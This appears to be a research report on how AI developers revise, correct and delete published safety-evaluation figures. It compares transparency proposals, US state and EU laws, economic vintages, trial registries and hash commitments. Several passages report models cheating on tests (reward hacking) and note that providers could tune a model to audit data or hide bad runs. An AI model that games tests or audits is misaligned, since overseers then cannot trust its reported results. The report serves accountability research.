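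The proposal that comes closest to covering revisions, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), is for research papers. It sets out eight principles and gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each. To get 2 points for looking after its data and code, a paper needs numbered releases, a permanent identifier such as a DOI, and a statement of who maintains the data and code. The principle on full reporting requires a public list of reported errors and a policy for correcting them.

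Navaie would also have researchers publish a hash of each important file when they release it, so that anyone could detect a later change. A reader would still need a saved copy of the original to learn what had changed. Researchers who withhold hazardous material would have to publish a log entry that names the people who approved the decision and gives the date they will reconsider it.

The requirements are strictest for claims used to justify releasing a model, as many claims in system cards are. But Navaie designed the scheme for the research stage, before a developer writes a card.

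A trial on eight influential papers produced low scores. Two of the papers covered red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and one of these was OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. These two averaged zero for both full reporting and looking after data and code, so the GPT-4 report must have scored zero on both. The trial is small, and a second person checked only three of the papers.

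Navaie's summary of the trial doesn't match its table. According to the summary, independent verification and the treatment of uncertainty scored near zero in every group. In the table, independent verification averages between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The two principles that score zero in every group are the treatment of uncertainty and full reporting, which includes the policy on corrections, so corrections are neglected more than the summary suggests.

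### What the proposals require when a number changes

The proposals require very little of what a reader who relied on an old figure would want: a version number, a changelog, the old value next to the new one, and some notice of the change.

| Proposal | Version number | Changelog | Old value beside the new | Notice to people who used the old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | For the model, not the card | No | No | No |
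| EvalCards | For the model, in outside risk assessments | No | No | Partly, through a procedure for communicating corrections |
| Evaluation Cards | Optional label for superseded models and benchmarks | No | No | No |
| Navaie's principles | Yes, for full marks | Partly, through a public record of errors and responses | No | Public posting only |

STREAM does cover one kind of revision, a change in how a developer interprets its results. A developer can register in advance which results would count as dangerous, and it should acknowledge any later change to that interpretation. Developers also have to state whether they set a threshold before or after running the test. These rules would help readers follow a redefined threshold, but they don't help with a mistyped score or a rerun.

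A criterion for revisions would be easy to add in STREAM's format. The minimum could be a dated note identifying the changed result, and full credit could also require the old value, the reason and any affected conclusions. OpenAI's note about Astra's HealthBench scores would get half credit, because it discloses a misconfiguration but leaves out the old values. Anthropic's BrowseComp entry in the Opus 4.6 card would get close to full credit, because it gives both scores, the reason and the number of affected problems. OpenAI's launch post for Astra would get no credit for the hallucination rates that OpenAI changed and then restored.

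NIST could give such a rule more weight by including it in its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, which was still a draft in January 2026.

### Adoption by developers

None of these four publications names a developer that has adopted its proposal, but AI companies have commented on drafts of STREAM and received Reed and colleagues' grades before publication. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed, although they didn't measure this. A developer could meet many of STREAM's criteria without mentioning it, so the best evidence of STREAM's influence would be a repeat of Reed and colleagues' study on cards from 2026.

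The effort of compliance is probably not the main obstacle, since McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Navaie points to competition, because a company that invites hostile checks of its safety claims spends time and effort on them but gains little if its rivals don't do the same. He suggests that conferences, regulators or government buyers could require the checks, and that funders could set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for them. Conferences and funders have little influence over a company that publishes system cards on its own website, so the pressure would have to come from regulators and large customers.

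Evaluation Cards needs less cooperation because it can collect whatever is already public. The project is working to integrate with Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and is in contact with the US and UK government institutes that test AI. If developers' reports appeared there next to independent results, customers could spot omissions more easily. But the tool can't recover a setting that nobody published or an old score that a developer overwrote before anyone copied it.

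## Laws on publishing, redacting and keeping evaluation records

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to report some information about safety tests. None of the three state laws requires a developer to announce that it has changed a published test result. The EU's code of practice requires a changelog, but in a report to the regulator that the public may never see.

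### Who and what the laws cover

The first of these laws was California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main section, codified as California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), still matched the bill's wording in May 2026.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the act's text and set its start date at 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require independent safety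 audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The reporting rules concern "catastrophic risk", the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

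Many of the figures that developers revise fall outside this definition. The hallucination rates that OpenAI changed in its Astra launch post have no obvious link to such an incident. A bioweapons test score does have one, so a mistake like the one in Anthropic's Opus 4 card would count if a developer made it today. Automated AI research isn't on the list of dangers, but a developer may cover it in its framework, the document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. The laws also ban false statements about whether a large developer follows its framework.

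The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can use the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for the code, and Anka Reuel, who later criticized the Astra card, was a vice-chair. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could only start enforcing them a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

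### The requirements compared

In the EU column, "Measure" refers to a measure in the code's safety and security chapter. The AI Office is the Commission's regulator for these models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
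| What must developers publish about tests? | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by release (§ 22757.12(c)) | The same (§ 1421(3)) | The same, in machine-readable form (Sec. 10(c)) | A high-level summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2) |
| Must they date, explain or announce changes? | Only material changes to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days (§ 22757.12(b)) | The same (§ 1421(2)) | The same (Sec. 10(b)) | Yes, with a changelog, version number and date, in the framework and the report to the AI Office (Measures 1.3 and 7.6) |
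| What may they redact? | What they must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law (§ 22757.12(f)) | The same (§ 1421(5)) | The same (Sec. 10(g)) | In public, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards (Measure 10.2). For the AI Office, only what national security law requires (Measure 7.7) |
| How long must they keep records? | Five years for redacted information (§ 22757.12(f)) | The same (§ 1421(5)) | The same (Sec. 10(g)), and audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years (Sec. 10(d)) | At least ten years after release for evaluation records (Measure 10.1) |
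| Who may see unpublished records? | The state gets summaries of risks from internal use (§ 22757.12(d)) | The same (§ 1422(2)) | The same (Sec. 10(e)), and auditors may see unredacted documents (Sec. 10(d)) | The AI Office (Measures 7.7 and 10.1) |
| Must the records let a third party repeat the test? | No | No | No | Measures 7.3 and 10.1 require descriptions and results, but don't set this standard |
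| What are the penalties for false statements? | Up to $1 million per violation (§§ 22757.12(e) and 22757.15) | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation (§§ 1421(4) and 1427) | The same as New York (Secs. 10(f) and 25) | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information on request (AI Act, Article 101) |

Under the state laws, a "summary" of results could be one sentence stating that the model stayed below a threshold, because the laws don't require base figures such as the number of trials. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card, and most of the figures in today's cards go well beyond it. The only date a report must include is the model's release date, so a developer could legally publish several editions without anything to distinguish them.

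The state laws cover only one of the four reasons published figures change, redefinition. If a developer keeps its danger thresholds in its framework and makes a material change to one, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can correct a score, rerun a test or remove a result without explaining why.

The laws do cover corrections to other documents. In New York and Illinois, a large developer has to file a statement with its business address, major owners and contact details, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the statement. In all three states, a developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to update reports on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks.

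### Repeating and checking tests

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The New York State Senate text repeals the bill's entire article on AI models, including that requirement, and the new sections, 1420 to 1429, contain nothing about replication.

Lawmakers had already removed another outside check. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A draft of California's SB 53 also included annual audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law has none.

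New York could restore some of this without new legislation. Section 1429 lets the responsible office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A rule requiring dated changelogs would easily fit that description. A rule about repeating tests might be harder to justify, because the legislature considered one and removed it.

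Illinois comes closest of the three to a rule about checking results, because the summaries it requires must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". If developers publish structured data files, anyone who saves each edition could compare them automatically and avoid the problems that change trackers have with reformatted pages. But the Act doesn't define "machine-readable", so a developer might argue that an ordinary PDF qualifies.

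Signatories to the EU code must provide much more detail, nearly all of it to the AI Office. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to give the office a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The report describes how the developer ran and scored each test, how it got the best performance from the model, and how the scores compare with human results and across model versions. These requirements overlap heavily with voluntary checklists such as STREAM. The code's appendix on evaluations sets further rules for the tests themselves. The office could recompute some results from the report, but none of the chapter's reporting measures gives the public these records.

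Signatories also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples might reveal that a grader misunderstands the task, but they are a poor check on a low failure rate. If a model fails 6% of the time, five random samples have a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of including no failures. The office would need 49 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The office can ask for more samples, and the signatory then has to provide a "sufficiently large" number.

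### Redacted and deleted figures

The state laws protect a redacted figure better than a published one. A developer that redacts a number must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the number for five years. None of the three laws requires it to keep a copy of a number it publishes and later deletes. A figure on a web page may not stay public, though the legislators presumably assumed it would.

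People outside the company may never see a redacted figure that it keeps. The laws in California and New York don't name anyone who is entitled to read the full text, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. Developers regularly send both states summaries of risks from models they use internally, but both legislatures exempted these from public-records requests. New York's exemption covers assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a leftover from copying California's law, where the duty is in the main publication section.

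From 2028, Illinois law will entitle auditors to see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR similar access. A developer can't choose an auditor in which it has a financial interest or tie the auditor's fee to the findings. But it can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies, which would make it hard to compare two long editions of a report.

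The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. The Illinois General Assembly gave state officials access only to the redacted report, so an auditor can see more than the attorney general can. If officials obtain the full report or the auditor's working papers, those documents are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

In the EU, the regulator sees nearly everything, and the main uncertainty is whether signatories to the code of practice must keep old versions of their evaluation records. The code's transparency chapter requires them to document matters such as a model's design and training, and to keep previous versions of that documentation for at least ten years after release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. But the *General Purpose AI Code of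 Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for systemic-risk models, including their evaluations, to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. Under that measure, signatories must keep their descriptions of tests and results "up-to-date" and retain the documentation for ten years, but it doesn't mention previous versions.

A signatory that wants to be safe should keep both the old and the new result. Read literally, the measure allows it to overwrite the old one, but there are good arguments against that reading. The measure also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and a record of a release decision makes little sense without the result that supported it. The code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

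### A hypothetical correction under each law

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model with a system card. In one test under the company's framework, the model gave forbidden help with biological weapons in 12 of 200 trials, so the card reports a failure rate of 6%. Three months later, an employee discovers that the grader missed six harmful answers. The developer changes the rate to 9% without noting the correction and deletes the old version. The model hasn't changed. Assume all four laws are fully in force and the developer has signed the EU code.

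In California, the developer doesn't have to disclose the correction. It must publish a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and its framework hasn't changed. It doesn't have to keep the 6% figure either, because it never redacted that figure. A member of the public can read the new rate on the company's website, but a public-records request probably wouldn't produce the old one, since developers don't have to send their system cards to the state.

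The ban on false statements gives the developer a reason to fix the number. Publishing the original 6% wasn't a violation if the company did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Once the company knows about the grader's mistake, any new statement that repeats the 6% would be hard to defend, provided the difference is material. The law doesn't address whether leaving an old claim online counts as making a statement, so an outdated comparison in a launch post might not be a violation. Either way, the developer can stop publishing the false number without telling the people who relied on it.

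**New York.** The answers are the same as in California, unless the state adds its own publication rules. Under the replication requirement, the developer would have had to keep a record good enough for someone else to repeat the test, and another grader might then have found the six missed answers.

**Illinois.** The developer again has no duty to announce the change or keep the old figure, but its summary of the results must be machine-readable. From 2028 its annual audit also covers the ban on false statements, so an auditor could ask why the rate changed. The auditor's right to see unredacted documents doesn't help much if the developer has lawfully deleted the old edition. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and could criticize its failure to keep records in that assessment. The public might then learn about the change from the published audit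 report, unless the developer redacts that passage.

**European Union.** The developer's duty depends on whether the new rate materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A rate of 9% clearly would if the developer had set 8% as the highest acceptable rate. The developer would then have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, explain in a changelog how and why the report changed, and give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. It might also have to restrict or withdraw the model until it had reduced the risk.

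If the limit was 20%, the developer might not have to send the AI Office anything. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A corrected score doesn't change the model, so the exception could apply. The developer would still have to correct the evaluation records it keeps for the office.

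The public could end up with less information than in California. The developer can leave both rates out of its public summary, because the code asks only for a high-level description of the results. The code requires a changelog in the Model Report but not in the summary. The AI Office must handle what it receives under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. It may not have a copy of the old edition, since a developer can give it access through a web link instead of sending a file.

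### Penalties and enforcement

All three states ban any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined, and the fines are small for companies of that size. Only the attorney general can sue under these laws, so a customer or researcher who discovers a misleading figure can't. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

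Only California and the EU could have enforced these rules against developers by December 2026, because the laws in New York and Illinois don't take effect until January 2027. California has to file a civil suit to recover a penalty, which would normally leave a public court record. The European Commission can start with a request for information, which may stay between the AI Office and the developer, so a lack of news about such requests is weak evidence that the office hasn't made any.

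## Should superseded figures stay public?

The three US state laws don't require a developer to keep a published figure after replacing it, so whether the old number survives depends on habit and luck. The table compares ten revisions from the earlier sections by what an outsider could still do with the figure afterwards.

| Revised figure | Trace | Recompute | Rerun | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
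| OpenAI: Astra's hallucination rate (4.2% to 2% and back) | Yes, in a web archive | No | No | The archive happened to save the page, but OpenAI never gave the number of test items |
| OpenAI: Astra on HealthBench Professional (63.4 to 64.7) | Probably, from the launch post | New score only | No | The card explains the length penalty but not the misconfiguration |
| OpenAI: o3 on SimpleQA (49% to 54%) | Yes | Roughly | No | Both cards are public, but only OpenAI could be sure of having both snapshots |
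| Anthropic: Opus 4's cheating rate with the anti-cheating prompt (5% to 19%) | Yes | Ratios only | No | The old file stayed online, without counts |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.5's ARC-AGI-1 chart | Only with a copy of the first edition | No | Roughly, on the public puzzles | The changelog omits the old scores |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, several agents (86.81% to 86.57%) | Yes | Yes | Not exactly | The changelog gives the number of affected problems |
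| Anthropic: staff survey ("none" of 16, then 15 of 16 and one unknown) | Yes | Yes | No | METR saw details of the follow-up and published the count |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5's index score (161.3 to 159.46) | Yes | No | No | The benchmark results behind the score are private |
| METR: Opus 4.6's time horizon (about 14.5 hours to 12) | Yes, with effort | Yes | No | The code and run data are public, but most tasks are private |
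| Epoch AI: FrontierMath Tier 4 (50 problems to 43) | Yes, if the score has a date or version | Partly | No | The new set has a version label, but most problems are private |

Outsiders can't exactly rerun any of the ten tests, usually because the questions are private or the model snapshots are missing. Keeping old figures online wouldn't fix either problem. Outsiders can both trace and fully recompute only three results: the BrowseComp score, the survey result and METR's time horizon. In each case, somebody published a few counts or a data file. Keeping old figures public therefore helps with the two easier checks, tracing and recomputing.

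### Judging a release by the numbers of the day

A developer uses the figures it has at the time to decide whether to release a model. For the Opus 4 card, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 was under that limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close and released the model with its stricter protections.

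If a later regrade had changed the ratio to 1.8, readers who had only the new number would think the precaution needless, and if it had changed the ratio to 3.0, they would think the cautious decision obvious. Either judgment would be unfair to the people who made the decision in May 2025. The card already gives one regraded ratio without the original. Deloitte, the consulting firm that graded the plans, had updated its marking scheme since the trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the card gives that model's ratio only under the updated scheme (1.53).

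Wrong numbers keep circulating if they stay online. The Opus 4.1 addendum, for example, still refers readers to an edition with the 5% cheating rate. But deleting the old file wouldn't correct the people who have already read it. When the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommended the Opus 4 card on his weblog, he linked directly to the PDF because Anthropic didn't appear to have a landing page for it. If Anthropic removed that file, his readers would get an error message instead of the corrected rate. If it put a new edition at the same address, they would get the right rate, but anyone who had cited the old edition would appear to have misquoted it.

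A better solution is to give each card a permanent page that lists every edition with its date, and to put a notice at the front of each old file. Old editions cause harm when nothing shows that they are out of date, and a notice fixes that without destroying evidence.

### Scores from different versions of a test

People who want to know how fast models are improving need a series of scores, and each change of test breaks the series. A developer might argue that it is safer to remove the old scores, because readers will subtract them from new ones and get meaningless results. Such comparisons can mislead, as when a reader compares Opus 5's July index score with Mythos 5.1's September score and gets the two models in the wrong order.

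Removing old scores wouldn't prevent this mistake, since they would survive in news reports and saved copies, with even less context. Readers also need the old scores to find out how much the change of test mattered. When METR enlarged its task set, for example, some models' time horizons rose and others fell, so no single factor would convert the old figures to the new ones.

### Convenient corrections

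Even a conscientious developer is likely to look harder for mistakes in a disappointing result than in a pleasing one. Suppose 20 published results contain errors, ten in the model's favor and ten against it. Staff mostly recheck the disappointing results, so they find eight of the errors against the model but only two of those in its favor. All ten corrections are right, but eight of them make the model look better, and eight of the ten remaining errors are in its favor. An outsider could notice this pattern only by comparing the old and new values.

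By contrast, the changelogs for Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 system cards cover eight corrected scores for which both the old and new values are still available, and seven of the new values are less flattering. The exception is Sonnet 4's cheating rate with the anti-cheating prompt, which fell from 10% to 7%. Several of the corrections share a cause, such as the better cheating detector, so they aren't eight independent cases. They are still decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't correcting only the numbers that made it look bad, and Anthropic can cite them as evidence only because the old values are still available.

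A company that hasn't published a dated record of the model snapshot behind each score has less to offer in its defense when people accuse it of manipulation. Forlini recalls that Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. If Meta had published such a record, outsiders could at least have compared the denial with it.

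Some people will object that system cards are already too long. Willison noted that the Opus 4 card had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the Sonnet 3.7 card. A year later, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz had another 244 pages to cover only six weeks after the previous model, and he concentrated on what was new.

But old editions don't add pages to the current one, and a good changelog saves time for a reader like Mowshowitz. An early Anthropic changelog for that card has only one entry, a single line that replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) The entry doesn't change a score, but it shows that the score shouldn't be compared with one from a model that had to stop at a million tokens.

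### Dangerous details and private data

Some test results could help people misuse a model, but this is rarely a reason to delete a total. Nobody can learn to make a weapon from a failure rate of 12 in 200. Results for individual questions are riskier. If a developer listed which of its 33 questions on bioweapons a model got right, an attacker would learn which topics to trust the model on. A developer could keep the totals public and show the individual results only to auditors.

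Developers withhold their most sensitive results from the start. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says it keeps some thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons private but shares its complete assessment with outside testers. For nuclear risks, even Anthropic gets only high-level metrics from the US government agency that runs the tests.

Deletion makes sense when a developer publishes a hazardous passage or a private test question by mistake. Somebody may already have copied it, but leaving it up would make it easier to find. The developer can remove the text, keep the score, and record the removal and the reason for it in the changelog.

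Confidential data raises a different problem, because the public depends on a reviewer whom the developer has agreed to let in. METR describes a weakness of this arrangement in its pilot review of risks at several companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But a company that disliked how the review was going could have dropped out without the public knowing it had taken part, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information.

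### Economic data and clinical trials

Economists have dealt with revised figures for decades. On 30 January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. President Obama signed a large stimulus package on 17 February. Ten days later, the bureau revised its estimate to 6.2%, and in 2011 to 8.9%. Anyone who thinks the stimulus was too small has to consider that the official figure was 3.8% when Congress passed it.

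Economists can make this argument because the old figures are easy to find. They use the word "vintage" for a dataset as it stood on a particular day. The bureau keeps an archive of its earlier estimates, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a database called ALFRED, where users can choose a past date and get the figures available then. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes "revision triangles", tables with a row for each release and a column for each period.

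Anthropic could present its capability index in the same way. This triangle uses the scores printed in the text of four of its cards.

| Edition | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 158.3 | | | |
| June 2026 | 158.91 | 161.29 | | |
| July 2026 | | 161.3 | 162.1 | |
| September 2026 | | 159.46 | 160.73 | 161.98 |

Readers can compare models along a row and see revisions down a column. The triangle also shows that Anthropic didn't print a new score for Mythos Preview in July or September.

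Vintages, the archived earlier versions of official statistics, have a limit that would also apply to AI results. They preserve the published estimates but not the confidential survey answers behind them, so outsiders can trace a figure much more easily than they can recompute it. Statistical agencies also announce their revision schedules in advance, which makes it harder to arrange a convenient revision. AI developers evaluate their own products and revise the results whenever they like.

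Clinical trial registries were designed with that conflict of interest in mind. Companies and universities register a trial's main outcome on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before they enrol the first patient. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, keeps each dated version of an entry and lets anyone compare two of them, so readers can see if a company planned to count heart attacks and later switched to blood pressure. An AI developer that redefines a danger threshold after seeing a result makes a similar change.

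But somebody has to check the public record. In late 2015 and early 2016, a team at Oxford led by Ben Goldacre compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans researchers had set out beforehand. The team found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction in 58 of them and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters. The public record evidently hadn't stopped researchers from changing their outcomes, though the team would have had much less evidence without it. Registries also don't verify that an entry is true, and a sponsor can change one without giving a convincing reason.

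### Committing to a results file

Archives and edit histories preserve only what a developer has published. For a private results file, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash, the kind of short code that change trackers use to detect edits. The hash is a simple form of cryptographic commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly match it to a different file later.

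Take the test with 12 failures in 200 trials. The developer and the auditor would go through these steps:

1. The developer saves the results in one file, with a row for each trial that contains the prompt, the answer, the grade, the model snapshot and the version of the harness. It never edits this file again.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. The framework paper *IMMACULATE* (2026) writes the calculation as c = Hash(m‖r), where m is the file, r is the random number and ‖ means joining them together.
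3. It runs the result through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a code of 64 characters, and prints the code in the system card beside the 6% claim.
4. It sends the code to an independent timestamping service, which signs it with the date. The service never sees the file.
5. It stores the file and the random number securely.
6. Months later, it gives both to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the code matches the one in the card, the auditor has the original file.
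7. The auditor counts the failures and checks that there are 12 in 200.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents of a short file. If the file contained only the number of failures in 200 trials, an outsider could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a random number with 2²⁵⁶ possible values leaves too many combinations to try. The timestamp stops the developer from creating a file in December and claiming that it dates from June.

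The auditor can't use the hash to check a rerun, because the match has to be exact and some of the model's answers would normally differ. The hash is also no use if the developer has lost the file. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, explicitly assumes that the provider keeps the evidence available.

A developer that is willing to show an auditor only some of the rows can use a Merkle tree. It hashes each row with its own random number, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code remains, and publishes only that code. For 200 rows this takes eight rounds of pairing, and the auditor can check any row with at most eight other codes from the tree.

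*OVIG* uses Merkle trees and picks the parts to check at random after the provider has committed, so the provider can't prepare only those parts. Random checks would also help find grading mistakes. If a grader had missed six harmful answers in 200, an auditor who correctly regraded 20 random rows would have a 47% chance of finding at least one, or an 83% chance with 50 rows.

The hash doesn't show that the file is correct, because a file full of wrong grades also gets a valid hash. If Anthropic's file had the right grades for Opus 4 and somebody copied the wrong cheating rate into the card, an auditor would have counted about 19% and caught the mistake. If the grades were wrong, the file would have given 5%, the hash would have matched, and the auditor would have had to reread the answers to notice the error.

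Developers could also cheat before they commit. A company could run a test ten times and hash only the best run, or hash several versions of a file and later show whichever one suited it. Printing one code beside each claim prevents the company from choosing between versions later. Preventing it from hiding the worse runs requires it to commit to a test plan, including the number of runs, before it starts. Even then, an auditor needs a way to detect runs the company didn't mention.

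The order of steps also matters for the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the provider sees the audit data before it commits to a model. Committing at that point would prevent the provider from swapping the model later, but the provider could already have tuned it to the audit data.

More elaborate systems record the test as it happens. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one for scoring grant applications with a language model. The model runs inside a protected part of a processor, which hashes the input and the output and signs both hashes along with a timestamp. An auditor can then confirm that a particular set-up produced a particular output, but not that the output is a good judgement of the application.

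Anthropic has already used hash commitments to withhold dangerous details. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Describing the unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes of the details for many of them and promised to reveal the specifics after the fixes. Anthropic could do the same with a dangerous test result. Publishing a hash would also make it harder to abandon a review silently, because outsiders would know that a file existed and could ask why no auditor had reported on it.

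### A minimal record for a changed figure

A short note is enough for most revisions, without cryptography. It should be short because developers have been slow to fill in longer forms, as *Evaluation Cards* points out. Six fields would cover nearly everything a reader needs: the old value, the new value, the counts behind both, the date, the reason and the affected claims. If a developer removes a figure, it can write "removed" as the new value.

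The table is a completed record for Opus 4's cheating rate with the anti-cheating prompt, based on the original and corrected editions of Anthropic's card and the Opus 4.1 addendum.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old value | 5% |
| New value | 19% |
| Counts | Not published for either value |
| Date | August 2025 in the Opus 4.1 addendum, 2 September 2025 in the card |
| Reason | An error in the original number, which Anthropic doesn't describe |
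| Affected claims | The prompt reduces Opus 4's cheating by a factor of over 9 (now 2.7). Opus 4 does best with the prompt (now Sonnet 4, with 7%). Opus 4 may be more steerable than Sonnet 4 (now the reverse on this test). Reward hacking fell by an average of 67% from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 (now about 62%). |

Anthropic published everything in the first five rows except the counts and the nature of the error. It left readers to fill in the last row themselves, and the corrected card still contains all four of the old claims. To fill in that row, Anthropic would have had to search the card for sentences that depended on the 5%.

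The entry for the average also shows why each changed figure needs its own record. In the same revision, Anthropic raised Opus 4's rate with minimal instructions after enlarging the sample. Recomputing the average one change at a time shows that the error accounts for about 5 of the 6 points by which the average fell, and the larger sample accounts for the rest.

The missing counts also make the new claims harder to check. Sonnet 4's rate of 7% is clearly lower than Opus 4's 19% only if Anthropic ran each model at least about 60 times, assuming equal numbers of independent runs. It probably did, but readers can't confirm this from any of the three documents.
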